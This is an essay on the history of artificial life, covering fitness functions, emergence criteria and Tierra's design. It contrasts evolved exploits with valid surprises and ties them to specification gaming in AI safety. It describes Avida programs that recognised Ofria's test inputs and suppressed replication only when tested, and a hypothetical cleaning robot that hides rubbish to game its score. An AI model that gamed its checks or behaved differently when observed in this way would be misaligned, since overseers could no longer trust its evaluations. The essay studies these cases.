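# Artificial life, emergent surprise and the reading of evolved exploits

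## Digital evolution, fitness functions and the artificial life field

Digital evolution is the evolution of programs or simulated creatures inside a computer, where they are stored as data such as strings of bits or short programs. The computer copies these items, changes some of the copies at random, and lets some leave more copies than others. After enough rounds, the population contains items that nobody wrote. The field of artificial life, which got its name in the late 1980s, studies life by building systems with lifelike behaviour, mostly in software. Digital evolution was one of its main tools from the start.

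The people who ran these systems often got results they had not planned. Some were better than they had hoped. Others scored well for a silly reason, such as a bug in the simulator, and were useless for the intended purpose.

### Copying, variation and selection

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers, takes its account of evolution from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He holds that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and a difference in fitness, whatever the material. Replication and variation are easy to arrange in a computer, by copying a data structure in memory and changing parts of it at random. Selection takes more thought, because somebody has to decide what makes one item leave more copies than another.

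The most common method in early artificial life was the genetic algorithm. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes it in four steps. First, the researcher starts with a random population of "chromosomes", each representing an organism or a candidate solution to a problem. Second, the computer calculates the fitness of every chromosome. Third, it selects parents according to fitness and builds a new population from them through mutation (random changes) and crossover (swapping parts between two parents). Fourth, it returns to the second step, and each repetition is called a generation.

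The formula in the second step is the fitness function, which the researcher uses to score candidates and so decide which ones reproduce. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the researcher wants a legged robot to walk steadily, so the fitness function measures how far the robot gets before it falls. The controllers that get farthest become the parents of the next batch.

Suppose four controllers carry the robot 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. One selection rule that Mitchell and Forrest describe discards the worse half and copies each survivor once, so the 3-metre and 4-metre controllers each hold two places in the next generation. Another rule gives each controller offspring in proportion to its score. With N places to fill, a controller with score f gets N × f / F offspring on average, where F is the sum of all the scores. Here F is 10 and N is 4, so the best controller gets an average of 1.6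 offspring and the worst gets 0.4. Both rules use only the score and take no account of how the robot moved.

Mitchell and Forrest call a fitness function of this kind "exogenous", meaning that it comes from outside the evolving population and the researcher fixes it in advance. In one of their examples, a model by Hinton and Nowlan, each individual is a neural network with 20 possible connections and only one correct setting out of 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million. Each network gets 1,000 random guesses at its unfixed connections, and the fewer it needs, the higher its fitness. The modellers wrote the correct setting into the program, so there is no doubt about what they wanted.

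Selection can also work without a stated goal. In a model by Ackley and Littman, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, simulated agents wander over a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Agents gain energy by eating, die if their energy runs too low, and can reproduce if they have enough. Their fitness is "endogenous", meaning it results from everything that happens to them during their lives rather than from an imposed ranking.

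Lehman and colleagues compare the first arrangement to horse breeding and the second to natural selection. In the second kind of system, the scarce resource is often the computer itself. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1993) described self-copying programs that compete for memory space and processor time in Tierra, the virtual computer he built for them. Goal-free systems still involve a lot of design. Ray wrote the instruction set and the rules for sharing out memory, which he called the "physics and chemistry" of his programs' universe, but he did not specify what a good program should do.

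### The 1987 workshop and the people who came

Engineers were using evolution well before the field of artificial life existed. Mitchell and Forrest trace the idea to several computer scientists of the 1950s and 1960s who worked independently and wanted a tool for optimisation. Ingo Rechenberg's "evolution strategies", the "evolutionary programming" of Fogel, Owens and Walsh, and John Holland's first work on genetic algorithms all date from the 1960s. Holland set out his work in a book in 1975. By 1993 these methods were known collectively as "evolutionary computation", and their applications included circuit design, job-shop scheduling and weather prediction. The fitness function developed out of this work on practical problems.

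Artificial life began as a distinct field with a workshop at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico on 21–25 September 1987. Christopher Langton, of the laboratory's Center for Nonlinear Studies, organised it. Langton (1987) advertised it on Usenet, in a reply to a thread about life not based on carbon, and promised a $100 prize for the most lifelike system in software, hardware or "wetware". His report on the workshop appeared in the *Whole Earth Review* the following spring, with photographs and captions by Kevin Kelly. Langton put the attendance at 160 and named the Santa Fe Institute and Apple Computer as sponsors alongside his centre. Kelly counted thirty talks and twenty demonstrations over the five days. Edge's profile *Christopher G. Langton* names him as the main organiser of the 1990 and 1992 workshops as well.

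The meeting drew people from many fields. Larry Yaeger, who worked with Apple's Vivarium project, edited twelve hours of videotape from it and wrote an accompanying guide. Yaeger (1987), in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, lists chemists' theories of the origin of life, cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple local rules), computer-grown plants and a talk on nanotechnology by Eric Drexler. Holland spoke on genetic algorithms. The zoologist Richard Dawkins showed his "biomorphs", drawings that a user breeds by picking favourites, and the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when computers would reach human-level intelligence. Ray came to the field later. He had written his thesis on tropical vines and bought his first computer in 1988. When he learned that a field was forming around the project he had in mind, he wrote to Langton, and he visited the artificial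 life group in New Mexico in October 1989.

Some people at the workshop already distrusted the fitness function. Langton reported a shared view that it ought to be "an emergent property of the system". Emergence is behaviour of the whole that the rules for the parts do not state and that is hard to predict from them, so an emergent fitness function would arise from what the organisms do to one another and to their surroundings. Yaeger criticised a talk by Stewart Wilson, who planned to base all selection on a fitness function defined beforehand. Yaeger wrote that such a system might evolve behaviour that one could specify explicitly but could never show emergent properties. He also noted that nobody at the meeting could suggest a truly open-ended alternative.

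Yaeger's objection was too strong, since fixed fitness functions later produced a great deal of behaviour that nobody had specified, much of it unwelcome. Still, it reflects a difference in outlook between the new field and the older engineering work. Engineers treat the fitness function as a statement of the job, while Langton and Yaeger in 1987 saw it more as a limit on what evolution could do.

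This distinction does not divide researchers into two separate groups. The page *Evolutionary robotics*, from the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), calls the evolution of robot bodies and behaviour a sub-field of artificial life. It faces hard practical tests, because behaviour that works in simulation often fails on a physical machine, a loss that roboticists call the reality gap. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff presented an early paper in the field, *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), at a conference on the simulation of adaptive behaviour. Mitchell and Forrest left evolutionary robotics out of their survey because it uses the genetic algorithm as a "black box" for design, though they granted that this was an important role for the algorithm in artificial life. Some individuals also worked on both sides. Stephanie Forrest belonged to the group that Ray visited in 1989,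 and she co-wrote both the 1993 survey and, with many others, Lehman and colleagues' collection. Ray also co-wrote the collection, as did Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures became some of the best-known products of digital evolution.

### Exploits and unexpected valid solutions

The body shape of the legged robot, which is scored on distance before falling, can also evolve along with its controller. In the first generations almost nothing can walk, and a random body shuffles a few centimetres and falls over. A mutation might then produce a stiff pole two metres tall. When it topples forward, its midpoint travels about a metre before it hits the ground. That beats every shuffler in the population, so the pole leaves the most offspring, and slightly taller offspring score slightly higher. If nothing limits height and the trial is short, the tallest pole will outscore any walker.

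This is an exploit, an evolved behaviour that scores well, or survives, in a way that defeats the researcher's aim. It comes from a misspecified fitness function, one that does not give its highest scores to the behaviour the researcher had in mind. The example is a slightly simplified version of a real case, in which Sims scored simulated bodies on their speed across the ground and got tall creatures that fell over. Lehman and colleagues think such results are probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises the people who use it. Their explanation is that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the real task. For example, it is simpler to evolve a tall body that falls over than one that walks by moving several limbs in a coordinated rhythm.

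An unexpected valid solution is a behaviour that nobody foresaw but that does what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from research that Cully and his co-workers published in 2015. The team used simulation to build up a stock of gaits for a six-legged robot with a fixed body, so that if the robot was damaged it could find a gait that still worked. Their algorithm searched for the fastest gait at every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk with all six feet at zero, but the algorithm evolved a controller that flipped it onto its back and walked it on its elbows with its feet in the air. This gait looks absurd, but it covers ground with each stride and would go on doing so in a longer trial.

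Even this result depended on what the team chose to score. The robot began the right way up, and its feet stayed off the ground for the whole scored period only because the team excluded the first few tenths of a second of the simulation. They did this to judge the settled gait rather than the starting position, so Lehman and colleagues reasonably count the result as valid. A team that needed the robot to carry a camera on its back would have called the same gait a failure.

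The researcher's intention, then, separates the two categories. The score can't separate them because both behaviours score well. Surprise can't either, because it depends on the observer as well as the system, and both behaviours may surprise everyone in the laboratory. AI safety researchers had the same difficulty with specification gaming, their term for satisfying the letter of an objective but missing its intent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. That seems right for anyone who has only the behaviour and the score. Most cases become easy once the researcher says what the experiment was for, and the hard ones are those in which the researcher never decided what it was for.

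Exploits are harder still to identify in systems without a goal. Ray wrote with delight that his creatures found endless ways to "exploit their neighbors", but he used the word as an ecologist would to describe a parasite and its host. He had hoped for an ecology, and parasites are part of one, so a program that reproduces by running its neighbour's code doesn't defeat anything he had asked for. It would be a mistake to call it an exploit in the same sense as the toppling pole.

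However, a researcher can have an aim even when the system has no fitness function. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with Avida, another system of self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving faster replication, so he tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Programs soon evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs and replicated quickly everywhere else. No fitness function had ranked these programs, but they had plainly defeated Ofria's aim. Interpreting a surprise from such a system therefore requires knowing what the researcher wanted at the time. A researcher who was open to any result and enjoyed the surprise was not overlooking a warning of this kind.

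### The question and the evidence

Artificial life researchers valued surprise, and some of their surprises were exploits. The hypothesis is that their taste for the unplanned led them to enjoy exploits as discoveries rather than read them as warnings that a strong search process will find the gap between a formula and what its author meant. If so, they should have greeted exploits more warmly than engineers who met the same behaviour, and should have been slower to draw a general lesson. Alternatively, they may have found exploits annoying, fixed them and moved on, as anyone would, or they may have laughed because a falling pole in a simulator harms nobody. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers often saw such results as a frustrating distraction, but also that the stories supplied laughs in research groups and comic relief in conference talks.

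Several kinds of evidence bear on this, all of them imperfect. Theoretical texts and manifestos record what the field's leaders said they valued, which may differ from how a programmer reacted to a broken simulator. Experimental papers are closer to the events, but Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers by convention report the final successful runs as if there had been no others, so many exploits never reached print. Engineering reports do describe faults, but the engineers needed a working device and would probably have disliked an exploit whatever their views on emergence. Testimony fills some of the gaps but is selective. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes, which they call "greatest hits", and nobody knows how many dull runs lie behind them. Outside observers bring their own theories. The literary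 scholar Katherine Hayles, for example, was interested in how the observer helps to construct the field by telling stories about it. AI safety researchers, who read the old cases later, were looking for warnings and already knew which lesson they wanted to draw. Hindsight is a problem with all of this material, because both an exploit and the warning drawn from it look obvious once somebody has explained them.

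## Why artificial life theory treated surprise as a sign of success

Artificial life researchers valued surprise partly because they wanted lifelike behaviour to come from the system and not from the programmer. If a flock appears on the screen when the program contains nothing about flocks, the system has produced it, which isn't true when a programmer writes out the path of every bird. Behaviour that nobody planned was therefore evidence of success, and the programmer's surprise was a quick, rough sign of it.

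Several writers turned this reasoning into criteria between 1989 and 2001. They disagreed about whether the definition should include surprise, and those who included it soon had to explain why engineers dislike surprise.

### Langton's case for building from the bottom up

Langton made the case in his introduction to the proceedings of the 1987 workshop, published in 1989, and reprinted the central passage about a decade later in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*. Biology, he wrote, has traditionally started with a whole organism and worked down through organs and cells to molecules. Artificial life starts with a large population of simple machines and works up, and its "key" concept is emergent behaviour. In nature, life emerges from the interactions of a great many non-living molecules without a central controller. Langton wanted the behaviour of artificial systems to emerge in the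 same way.

In a 1988 workshop report, Langton observed that the most lifelike systems at the workshop contained no rules for the behaviour of the whole. *An Artificial Life Anthology* (2026) quotes his preface to the proceedings, which lists "emergent rather than prespecified behavior" among the themes he thought many participants took from it.

Clockwork automata worked in the opposite way. In *Artificial Life*, a later version of the 1989 essay, Langton described a copper duck, built by Jacques de Vaucanson in eighteenth-century France, that drank, ate, quacked and splashed about. A single wing had more than 400 articulated pieces, and Vaucanson had to plan how they moved. A spectator could admire his skill but would learn little about how real ducks come to behave as they do.

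Langton also argued from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and starting state, whether that program will eventually stop. Later results extended this to every non-trivial property of a program's future behaviour. In practice, people are also limited to automating what they can explain how to do. Langton concluded that one cannot, in general, derive behaviour from a specification or a specification from behaviour, and that for some machines there is "no recourse but to run them".

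The word "some" matters because Turing's proof only rules out a method that works for every program, and many particular programs are easy to predict. But Langton drew a reasonable research plan from the proof. Working backwards from a complex behaviour to the rules that generate it is very hard, while writing simple rules and watching what they do is easy, so he recommended a general study of what can emerge from collections of simple parts. A researcher who follows that plan expects to learn by being surprised.

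The plan also gave researchers little basis for calling a result wrong. Langton thought that artificial intelligence had concentrated on producing intelligent solutions, whereas artificial life was concerned with ongoing behaviour, whatever state it ended in. Researchers who are only watching to see what happens have almost no goal that an exploit could defeat.

In a later essay, Langton went further and distinguished two senses of "make". A person makes a clock by assembling parts and gives it its purpose, whereas a living thing makes another by growth and division, and the offspring has its own purpose. Langton believed that people could assemble things that would then reproduce and evolve purposes of their own. On this view, a creature that stops serving its designer's purpose may be getting closer to being alive, although an engineer would call the change a malfunction.

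### Ray's criterion for synthetic life

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, turned the preference for unplanned behaviour into a requirement. The paper opens with a passage from a Thomas Pynchon novel about a mechanical chess player with no grandmaster hidden inside. Ray wanted to create life in a computer rather than simulate it, and he counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Synthetic life, he wrote, should evolve structures or processes "not designed-in or preconceived by the creator". Computer viruses copy themselves but fail this standard because they are unlikely to be able to evolve.

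The phrase contains two conditions, one about whether a structure was designed in and one about whether its creator preconceived it. Anyone can check the first by reading the original program, but the second depends on what the creator had in mind. A biologist might set up a world of self-copying programs, write no parasites, and still expect parasites to appear. Ray had hoped for an ecology, so on a strict reading the general idea of a digital parasite was not entirely new to him, even if the particular parasites were.

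Ray also argued that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". He noted that in most evolutionary simulations of the time, each individual had a fixed set of genes, each gene came in a fixed set of variants, and the simulator copied whichever individuals met its criteria. Since the individuals could not copy themselves, the programmer had to decide in advance what would count as success. Creatures that replicate on their own instead invent their own fitness functions, in Ray's terms, because they find ways to exploit one another and each new way changes what it takes to survive.

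Ray illustrated this with algae in a world without herbivores. Their fitness depends on how efficiently they turn sunlight into energy and energy into new cells. Then a variant appears that engulfs other algae. Its fitness also depends on finding, catching and digesting prey, while the other algae must now also avoid being eaten. Ray called this "pragmatic emergence", a term he took from the theorist Peter Cariani, who used it for a change in the criteria that control selection. Cariani ranked it above changes in a system's computations or in how its symbols relate to the world. Ray claimed that Tierra had achieved pragmatic emergence.

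The argument is strong against simulations that only reshuffle a fixed list of genes, but weaker against fixed fitness functions in general. A fitness function defines what counts as a good result but leaves open how a creature achieves it. Sims had not planned for his creatures to cover ground by toppling over, so artificial selection was quite creative in that case. Ray's "never" holds only if creativity means inventing new criteria of success, not just new ways to meet an old one.

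In the same paper, Ray quoted Cariani's warning that devices with evolving criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because their criteria might well diverge from ours. AI safety researchers said something similar decades later, but Cariani presented the divergence as a reason such devices would be useless, not as a danger. Ray ran his creatures only on a virtual computer. His most urgent reason was that evolving code on a real machine might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate. Although he had set the field's most demanding criterion for unplanned behaviour, he also took precautions against it, because he worried about programs escaping rather than about a badly chosen score.

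### Weak emergence

Ray's criterion depends partly on what the creator had in mind, but the philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a definition that did not depend on anyone's mind. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) begins with the problem that emergent phenomena seem to come entirely from their parts yet are somehow independent of them. Some philosophers explain this by saying that the whole has a causal power over its parts that the parts cannot account for. Bedau found that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and saw little sign that scientists needed it.

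His alternative applies to a system S made of small parts. A rule D, the "microdynamic", determines how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. P is a state of the whole system, made up entirely of states of the parts. The external conditions are the starting state plus any outside influences or random events. P is weakly emergent if it can be derived from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, so finding out whether P will happen requires going through the steps.

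Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either living or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The behaviour of a square block of four living cells is easy to work out by hand. Each cell has three living neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes. The "R pentomino" has only one more cell, but as far as anyone knows the only way to learn what becomes of it is to run it. It throws off debris for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau counts the limit on its growth as weakly emergent.

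Bedau's definition of weak emergence does not depend on surprise. He insisted that it concerns which derivations exist, not what people know, so even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to simulate the system to find the outcome. Someone who has watched the R pentomino a hundred times knows exactly where it will stop, but its final size is still weakly emergent.

Bedau called some patterns weakly emergent even though his team had predicted them. Norman Packard had built a model in which agents evolve strategies for finding resources, and Bedau and a colleague gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. They reasoned that a population needs enough mutation to try new strategies but not so much that it loses the good ones. Based on earlier runs, they predicted that mutation rates would evolve towards a band between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the rates did. The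 researchers then scrambled every agent's strategy at step 333,333, which made old information worthless and new attempts valuable. The average mutation rate rose sharply and later came back down, as their hypothesis implied.

Bedau tried to define weak emergence without reference to an observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later philosophical paper, reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what cannot be derived is really about knowledge, and offers a metaphysical interpretation in reply. If Wilson is right, weak emergence is closer to surprise than Bedau intended.

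The definition is still useful for sorting surprises by their cause. A designer who asked which body would score best on distance could have worked out the toppling pole on paper, since its midpoint travels half its height. Predicting the exact course of a run, with its random mutations, may well require a simulation, but showing that a tall pole beats a shuffler does not, so that result isn't weakly emergent. It surprised people because nobody had done the calculation, and a surprise of this kind is evidence of an oversight. The final size of the R pentomino, by contrast, surprises even people who have thought hard about it. Langton's argument that some machines have to be run applies to the R pentomino but not to the pole.

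### Creativity as originality plus effectiveness

Ray called natural selection creative without defining the word. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, worked for several years on whether evolution is creative. In *Aspects of Evolutionary Design by Computers* (1998), he divided the field into design optimisation, evolutionary art, artificial life forms and creative design. In *Is evolution creative?* (1999), he asked whether evolution can show some of the properties of creativity. Bentley and David Corne returned to the question in *An Introduction to Creative Evolutionary Systems* (2002), and explained how a user's choices, or a different way of encoding designs, can expand the range of what evolution produces.

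Whether evolution is creative depends a good deal on the definition of creativity. The standard definition in psychology says that a creative product must be original, which excludes copies, and effective, which excludes random noise. Evolution does well on both counts, since mutation supplies new forms and selection discards those that don't work.

Unlike weak emergence, this definition takes purpose into account, because a thing has to be effective at something. Whether an exploit counts as effective depends on who sets the standard. Sims's toppling creature was original, and it was effective by the fitness function but not by what Sims wanted. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows was original and effective by both standards. The definition can therefore separate an exploit from an unexpected valid solution, but only if people judge effectiveness by the purpose and not by the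 score.

Other accounts of creativity are more favourable to exploits. Some researchers described creativity as the removal of constraints. Exploits tend to appear where a programmer forgot to specify a constraint, so on that account a toppling creature is about as creative as a result can be. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor discussed creativity together with open-ended evolution and distinguished both from the usual work on optimisation. He argued that the designer has to consider the environment and how individuals interact, as well as the individuals themselves. Such a system may have no purpose against which to measure effectiveness, so creativity would be judged mostly by originality. Researchers later developed novelty search, which scores behaviour by how much it differs from earlier behaviour.

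Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprises may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. If so, a surprise on its own is only weak evidence that a particular system is good, because bad systems will produce surprises too.

### Design, observation, surprise

By the late 1990s, some artificial life researchers thought their colleagues used the word "emergence" too freely. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) opens by contrasting programmers, who debug a bank's accounting program when it behaves unexpectedly, with artificial life researchers, who may record a surprise in a society of simulated agents as "emergent behavior" and move on without always looking for the cause.

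Ronald and colleagues, who worked in the field, came very close to charging that its researchers enjoyed evolved exploits instead of learning from them. They gave no count of offenders, so their complaint does not show how common the problem was. They also quoted the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asked whether surprise at a robot's behaviour comes from a shortcoming in the analysis of its parts or from something else. The toppling pole is a good example of such a shortcoming.

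Their remedy was a test, which they hoped would serve as a certification mark that the community could approve. They modelled it on Turing's test for machine intelligence, which replaces a disputed definition with a judgement by an observer. It involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three clauses:

- *Design.* The designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language, L1.
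- *Observation.* The observer knows the design fully but describes the behaviour of the running system as a whole in a language, L2.
- *Surprise.* L1 and L2 are different languages, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Under the second clause, the observer must know the rules and still find the result surprising, because someone who doesn't know how a program works is easy to impress. Because people are easily surprised, the third clause depends on how "evanescent" the surprise is, meaning how easily the observer can work out the link between L1 and L2 and stop being amazed.

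Ronald and colleagues applied the test to four published systems. The first passed. It simulated wasps that placed bricks according to a table of local brick patterns and together built structures very like real nests. Langton's ant, a single simulated ant that moves over a grid of black and white squares, also passed. On a black square it paints the square white and turns left, and on a white square it paints the square black and turns right. After a very large number of moves, it begins to build a regular "highway" that extends indefinitely in one direction. A wheeled robot that followed walls failed because it had one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, and an observer who knew about both could easily work out that it would travel alongside a wall.

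The fourth system was Craig Reynolds's flock of simulated birds, in which each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their heading and moves towards their average position. Ronald and colleagues thought the flocking was clearly emergent when Reynolds reported it in 1987, but arguably no longer emergent when they wrote, because computer animators had used the technique so widely that it had stopped surprising anybody. The program and the flock had not changed, so the verdict depended partly on the audience. Bedau's definition would give the same answer both times.

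### The test applied to a toppling creature

None of these four systems is an exploit. Ronald and colleagues did not claim that the test applies to exploits, so using it on one extends their work.

A simulated creature that scores highly for walking because it is tall and falls over passes the test, at least when it is first discovered. The design and observation clauses are easy to satisfy. L1 is the language of body segments, joints, controllers, simulated physics and the rules for mutation. L2 is the language of whole-body behaviour, in which an observer who knows the design reports that the creature stands up, tips over and covers ground. The creature satisfies the third clause because the description of joints and mutation includes nothing about falling, and the designer, who expected a walker, is surprised.

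The six-legged robot on its back also passes the test. The designers describe legs, joints and a search over gaits, the observer describes a robot walking upside down, and the result surprised the team. The toppling creature passes too, although only one of them did what its designers wanted. None of the test's conditions concerns what the designer wanted, so the test cannot distinguish an exploit from a valid solution.

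Even if the designer's wishes enter through the fitness function, the test still cannot identify the toppling creature's behaviour as an exploit. Ronald and Sipper (2001) noted in *Surprise versus unsurprise* that designers of evolved robots usually state the fitness function in L2, as a description of overall behaviour. The test compares how the system is built (L1) with what it does (L2). An exploit depends on a gap between the formula in the fitness function and what its author meant by it. "Distance travelled" and "walking" both belong to L2, so the test cannot distinguish between them, even when a creature scores very well on distance without walking at all.

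Ronald and colleagues did consider one amendment. Cariani had defined emergence as a deviation of a system's behaviour from the observer's model of it, and they suggested that anyone who agreed with him would want to write down their expectations before the experiment. This would be an improvement, because it would stop people from claiming afterwards that they had been astonished. It still would not separate the toppling creature from the upside-down robot, since both violated their designers' expectations, and expectations are not the same as wishes. Separating them would take a fourth clause, requiring the designer to write down the purpose beforehand and then check whether the behaviour had served it. For an experiment like Tierra, the designer would often have nothing to write down.

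The test covers both welcome and unwelcome behaviour, which is reasonable because Ronald and colleagues were trying to define emergence, and either kind can be emergent. A problem arises only if people treat the certificate as praise, a use that Ronald and colleagues at least invited by proposing it as a mark of community approval. Sipper, one of those colleagues, repeated the test in the same words in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"* (2013). He also agreed with a list of emergent phenomena in evolved programs that included cooperation, modularity and bloat. Bloat is growth through code that adds little or nothing to a program's performance, and practitioners usually regard it as a nuisance. Sipper wrote that his own work had given him many surprises, and he thought that recognising emergence and studying its causes could help the field advance. That is a better response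 than only recording it.

### What kind of surprise an engineer can accept

The qualification about fading surprise is a partial defence. Once somebody has watched a replay of the toppling creature, the explanation takes a few seconds, so the surprise fades quickly. A strict observer would therefore withdraw the certificate, just as Ronald and colleagues refused one to the wall-following robot.

But this takes away the creature's certificate because it is easy to understand, when the right reason would be that nobody wanted it. The robot on its elbows is also easy to understand once one has seen it, so a strict observer would have to reject that too. An exploit that nobody can explain would keep its certificate until someone explained it. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, resisted explanation for a long time because it relied on physical effects in its chip that were very hard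 to trace.

In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), Ronald and Sipper printed a picture of a toy bridge that Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack had designed by evolution. The bridge was structurally stable but had no recognisable pillars, arches or cables, and Ronald and Sipper doubted that any reader would trust their life to it. They distinguished three degrees of surprise. "Unsurprise" is what classical engineers want, because they have theories that predict how a structure will behave. "Unsurprising surprise" stays within known bounds. In "surprising surprise", the observer is "totally and utterly taken aback".

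The middle category is for engineers who use neural networks or evolution. They cannot fully explain in L1 terms why the device works, so it still surprises them whenever they think about it, even though they expected it to work and it does. Ronald and Sipper compared this to planning your own surprise birthday party.

They also invented an example of how it can go wrong. An engineer trains a neural network to recognise the faces of troublemakers at the entrance to city hall. It succeeds 98.5% of the time in laboratory tests, but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance. The engineer discovers that the lighting is different but cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and connections, and can only retrain the network on site. They concluded that surprising surprise in engineering is almost always nasty.

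In artificial life, how much surprise is welcome depends on the system's purpose. Researchers who use it to test a theory about nature hope for no surprise, or at most a mild one. Those who explore a vaguely defined problem, such as how flocking might evolve, want new findings but not complete bewilderment. Only those who try to create new forms of life want surprising surprise, because a truly new form of life would astonish everybody. The same authors therefore welcomed surprise in some systems and feared it in others, which counts against the idea that people in the field simply had a taste for surprise and could not see past it.

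A year after Ronald and colleagues proposed the emergence label as a mark of approval, two of them proposed it as a warning. They suggested that companies could use the emergence test to review risks before launching a product. If a product contained technology that passed, the company should strictly review the product's testing before anyone approved it for production. As examples of what can go wrong, they mentioned anti-lock brakes that had failed dangerously and the handwriting recogniser in Apple's Newton, which a newspaper cartoon had mocked.

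In their 2001 paper, Ronald and Sipper applied the same ideas to robots and came closer to the subject of exploits. They wrote that emergent behaviours may "escape, frustrate or sometimes, serendipitously, exceed the designer's original intent". Their test does not distinguish between behaviours that frustrate the designer's intent and those that exceed it. They applied it to evolved robots without adding this distinction, and the robots passed.

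They also distinguished two kinds of trouble. An engineer may find it hard to produce a design at all, because evolution needs many runs and some of them fail, but the main loss is the engineer's time. The finished product may also behave oddly in the customer's hands, which can lead to deaths and lawsuits. They thought very rigorous testing could turn the second kind of trouble into the first, since the engineer would find the odd behaviour before the customer did.

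This advice is useful for failures like the face scanner's, where conditions changed, but less useful when the fitness function is misspecified. The 2001 paper describes a hypothetical evolved robot that clears rubbish from office floors at night and removes 72% of the items it finds. If the fitness function had counted the items still visible at the end of the night, the robot could have learned to push them under the cabinets. It would then have done well in twenty more offices if the tests there used the same count. Charles Ofria's programs in Avida exploited the test itself by stopping copying when they received his test inputs.

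Ronald and Sipper traced the difficulty to people's reason for using these methods: they want machines to do things that they cannot really specify and can only recognise when they see them. In the 2000 paper they added that any solution to a vaguely specified, complex task will be surprising and will therefore pass the emergence test. A person who watches a tall body fall over can see that it isn't walking. But the computer selects the parents of each generation by their scores, so the whole population may consist of such bodies by the time anyone looks.

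## Tierra and Avida: unplanned behaviour among self-replicating programs

Thomas Ray built Tierra in 1990 and wrote its first self-copying program by hand. Its mutant descendants included parasites, programs that resisted the parasites, and programs that took over the parasites' processors. Ray was delighted with all of them. Charles Ofria's experiment in Avida depended on the programs not getting faster at copying themselves, but they got faster anyway. The two cases are worth comparing because the programs were similar but the researchers wanted different things.

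### How Tierra works

In his 1992 working paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats processor time as the energy of his world and memory as its material. The memory, which he calls the "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. A creature is a program that occupies a stretch of it. Each creature has its own simulated processor, with a few registers that hold numbers, a small stack, and a pointer to the next instruction to execute.

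Ordinary machine code would not have worked, because almost any random change breaks a program. Ray took two ideas from molecular biology to get round this. The first was a small instruction set, about the size of the genetic code. Tierra has 32 instructions, each five bits long, and none of them includes a number. The language of the programming game Core War appears to have only ten operations, but Ray estimated that it has about 10<sup>11</sup> distinct instructions when the numbers attached to them are counted.

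The second idea was addressing by template. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction gives the exact numerical address of its destination. In Tierra, the jump is followed by a short pattern built from two instructions that do nothing, NOP_0 and NOP_1. The system searches outwards from the jump for the nearest complementary pattern, with the zeros and ones swapped, and continues execution after it. For example, a jump followed by 0001 lands just after the nearest 1110. If there is no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump has no effect and counts as an error.

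The search can continue past the creature's own boundary. Ray gave each creature exclusive write access to its own block of memory and to a second block where it builds its offspring, so no creature can overwrite another. But he let any creature read and execute any other creature's code, and all the parasitism in Tierra depends on that decision.

Two queues control processor time and death. The "slicer" gives each processor a short turn in rotation. Ray could make every turn the same length or let the length depend on the creature's size. The "reaper" starts killing creatures when the memory is about 80% full, taking them from the top of a queue that newborns enter at the bottom. Errors generally move a creature up the queue, and success at either of two difficult instructions generally moves it down, so badly broken programs die young and most others die of old age.

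Variation comes from three sources. Stray mutations flip about one bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions the system executes. Copying errors are more frequent, flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding two where they should add one.

Ray began each run with a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, which he had originally written to debug the simulator. It could only copy itself. Forty-eight of its instructions were no-operation instructions, arranged as twelve templates of four. The ancestor executed 839 instructions to produce its first offspring and 813 for each one after that. After about 400,000 instructions had been executed, the soup held some 375 creatures, enough to activate the reaper.

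### The first parasite

Ray numbered the ancestor's instructions from 0 to 79. Instructions 0 to 3 form the template 1111, which marks the beginning of the program, and instructions 75 to 78 form 1110, which marks the end. Instruction 79 is a spacer that separates the creature from its neighbour. The template 1100, at instructions 40 to 43, labels the copy routine.

Before it reproduces, the ancestor calculates its own length. It searches backwards for 1111 and finds that it begins at address 0. It then searches forwards for 1110 and gets 79, the address just after the end marker. It adds one for the spacer and subtracts the starting address to get 80. It then requests memory for an 80-instruction offspring, calls the copy routine, and divides.

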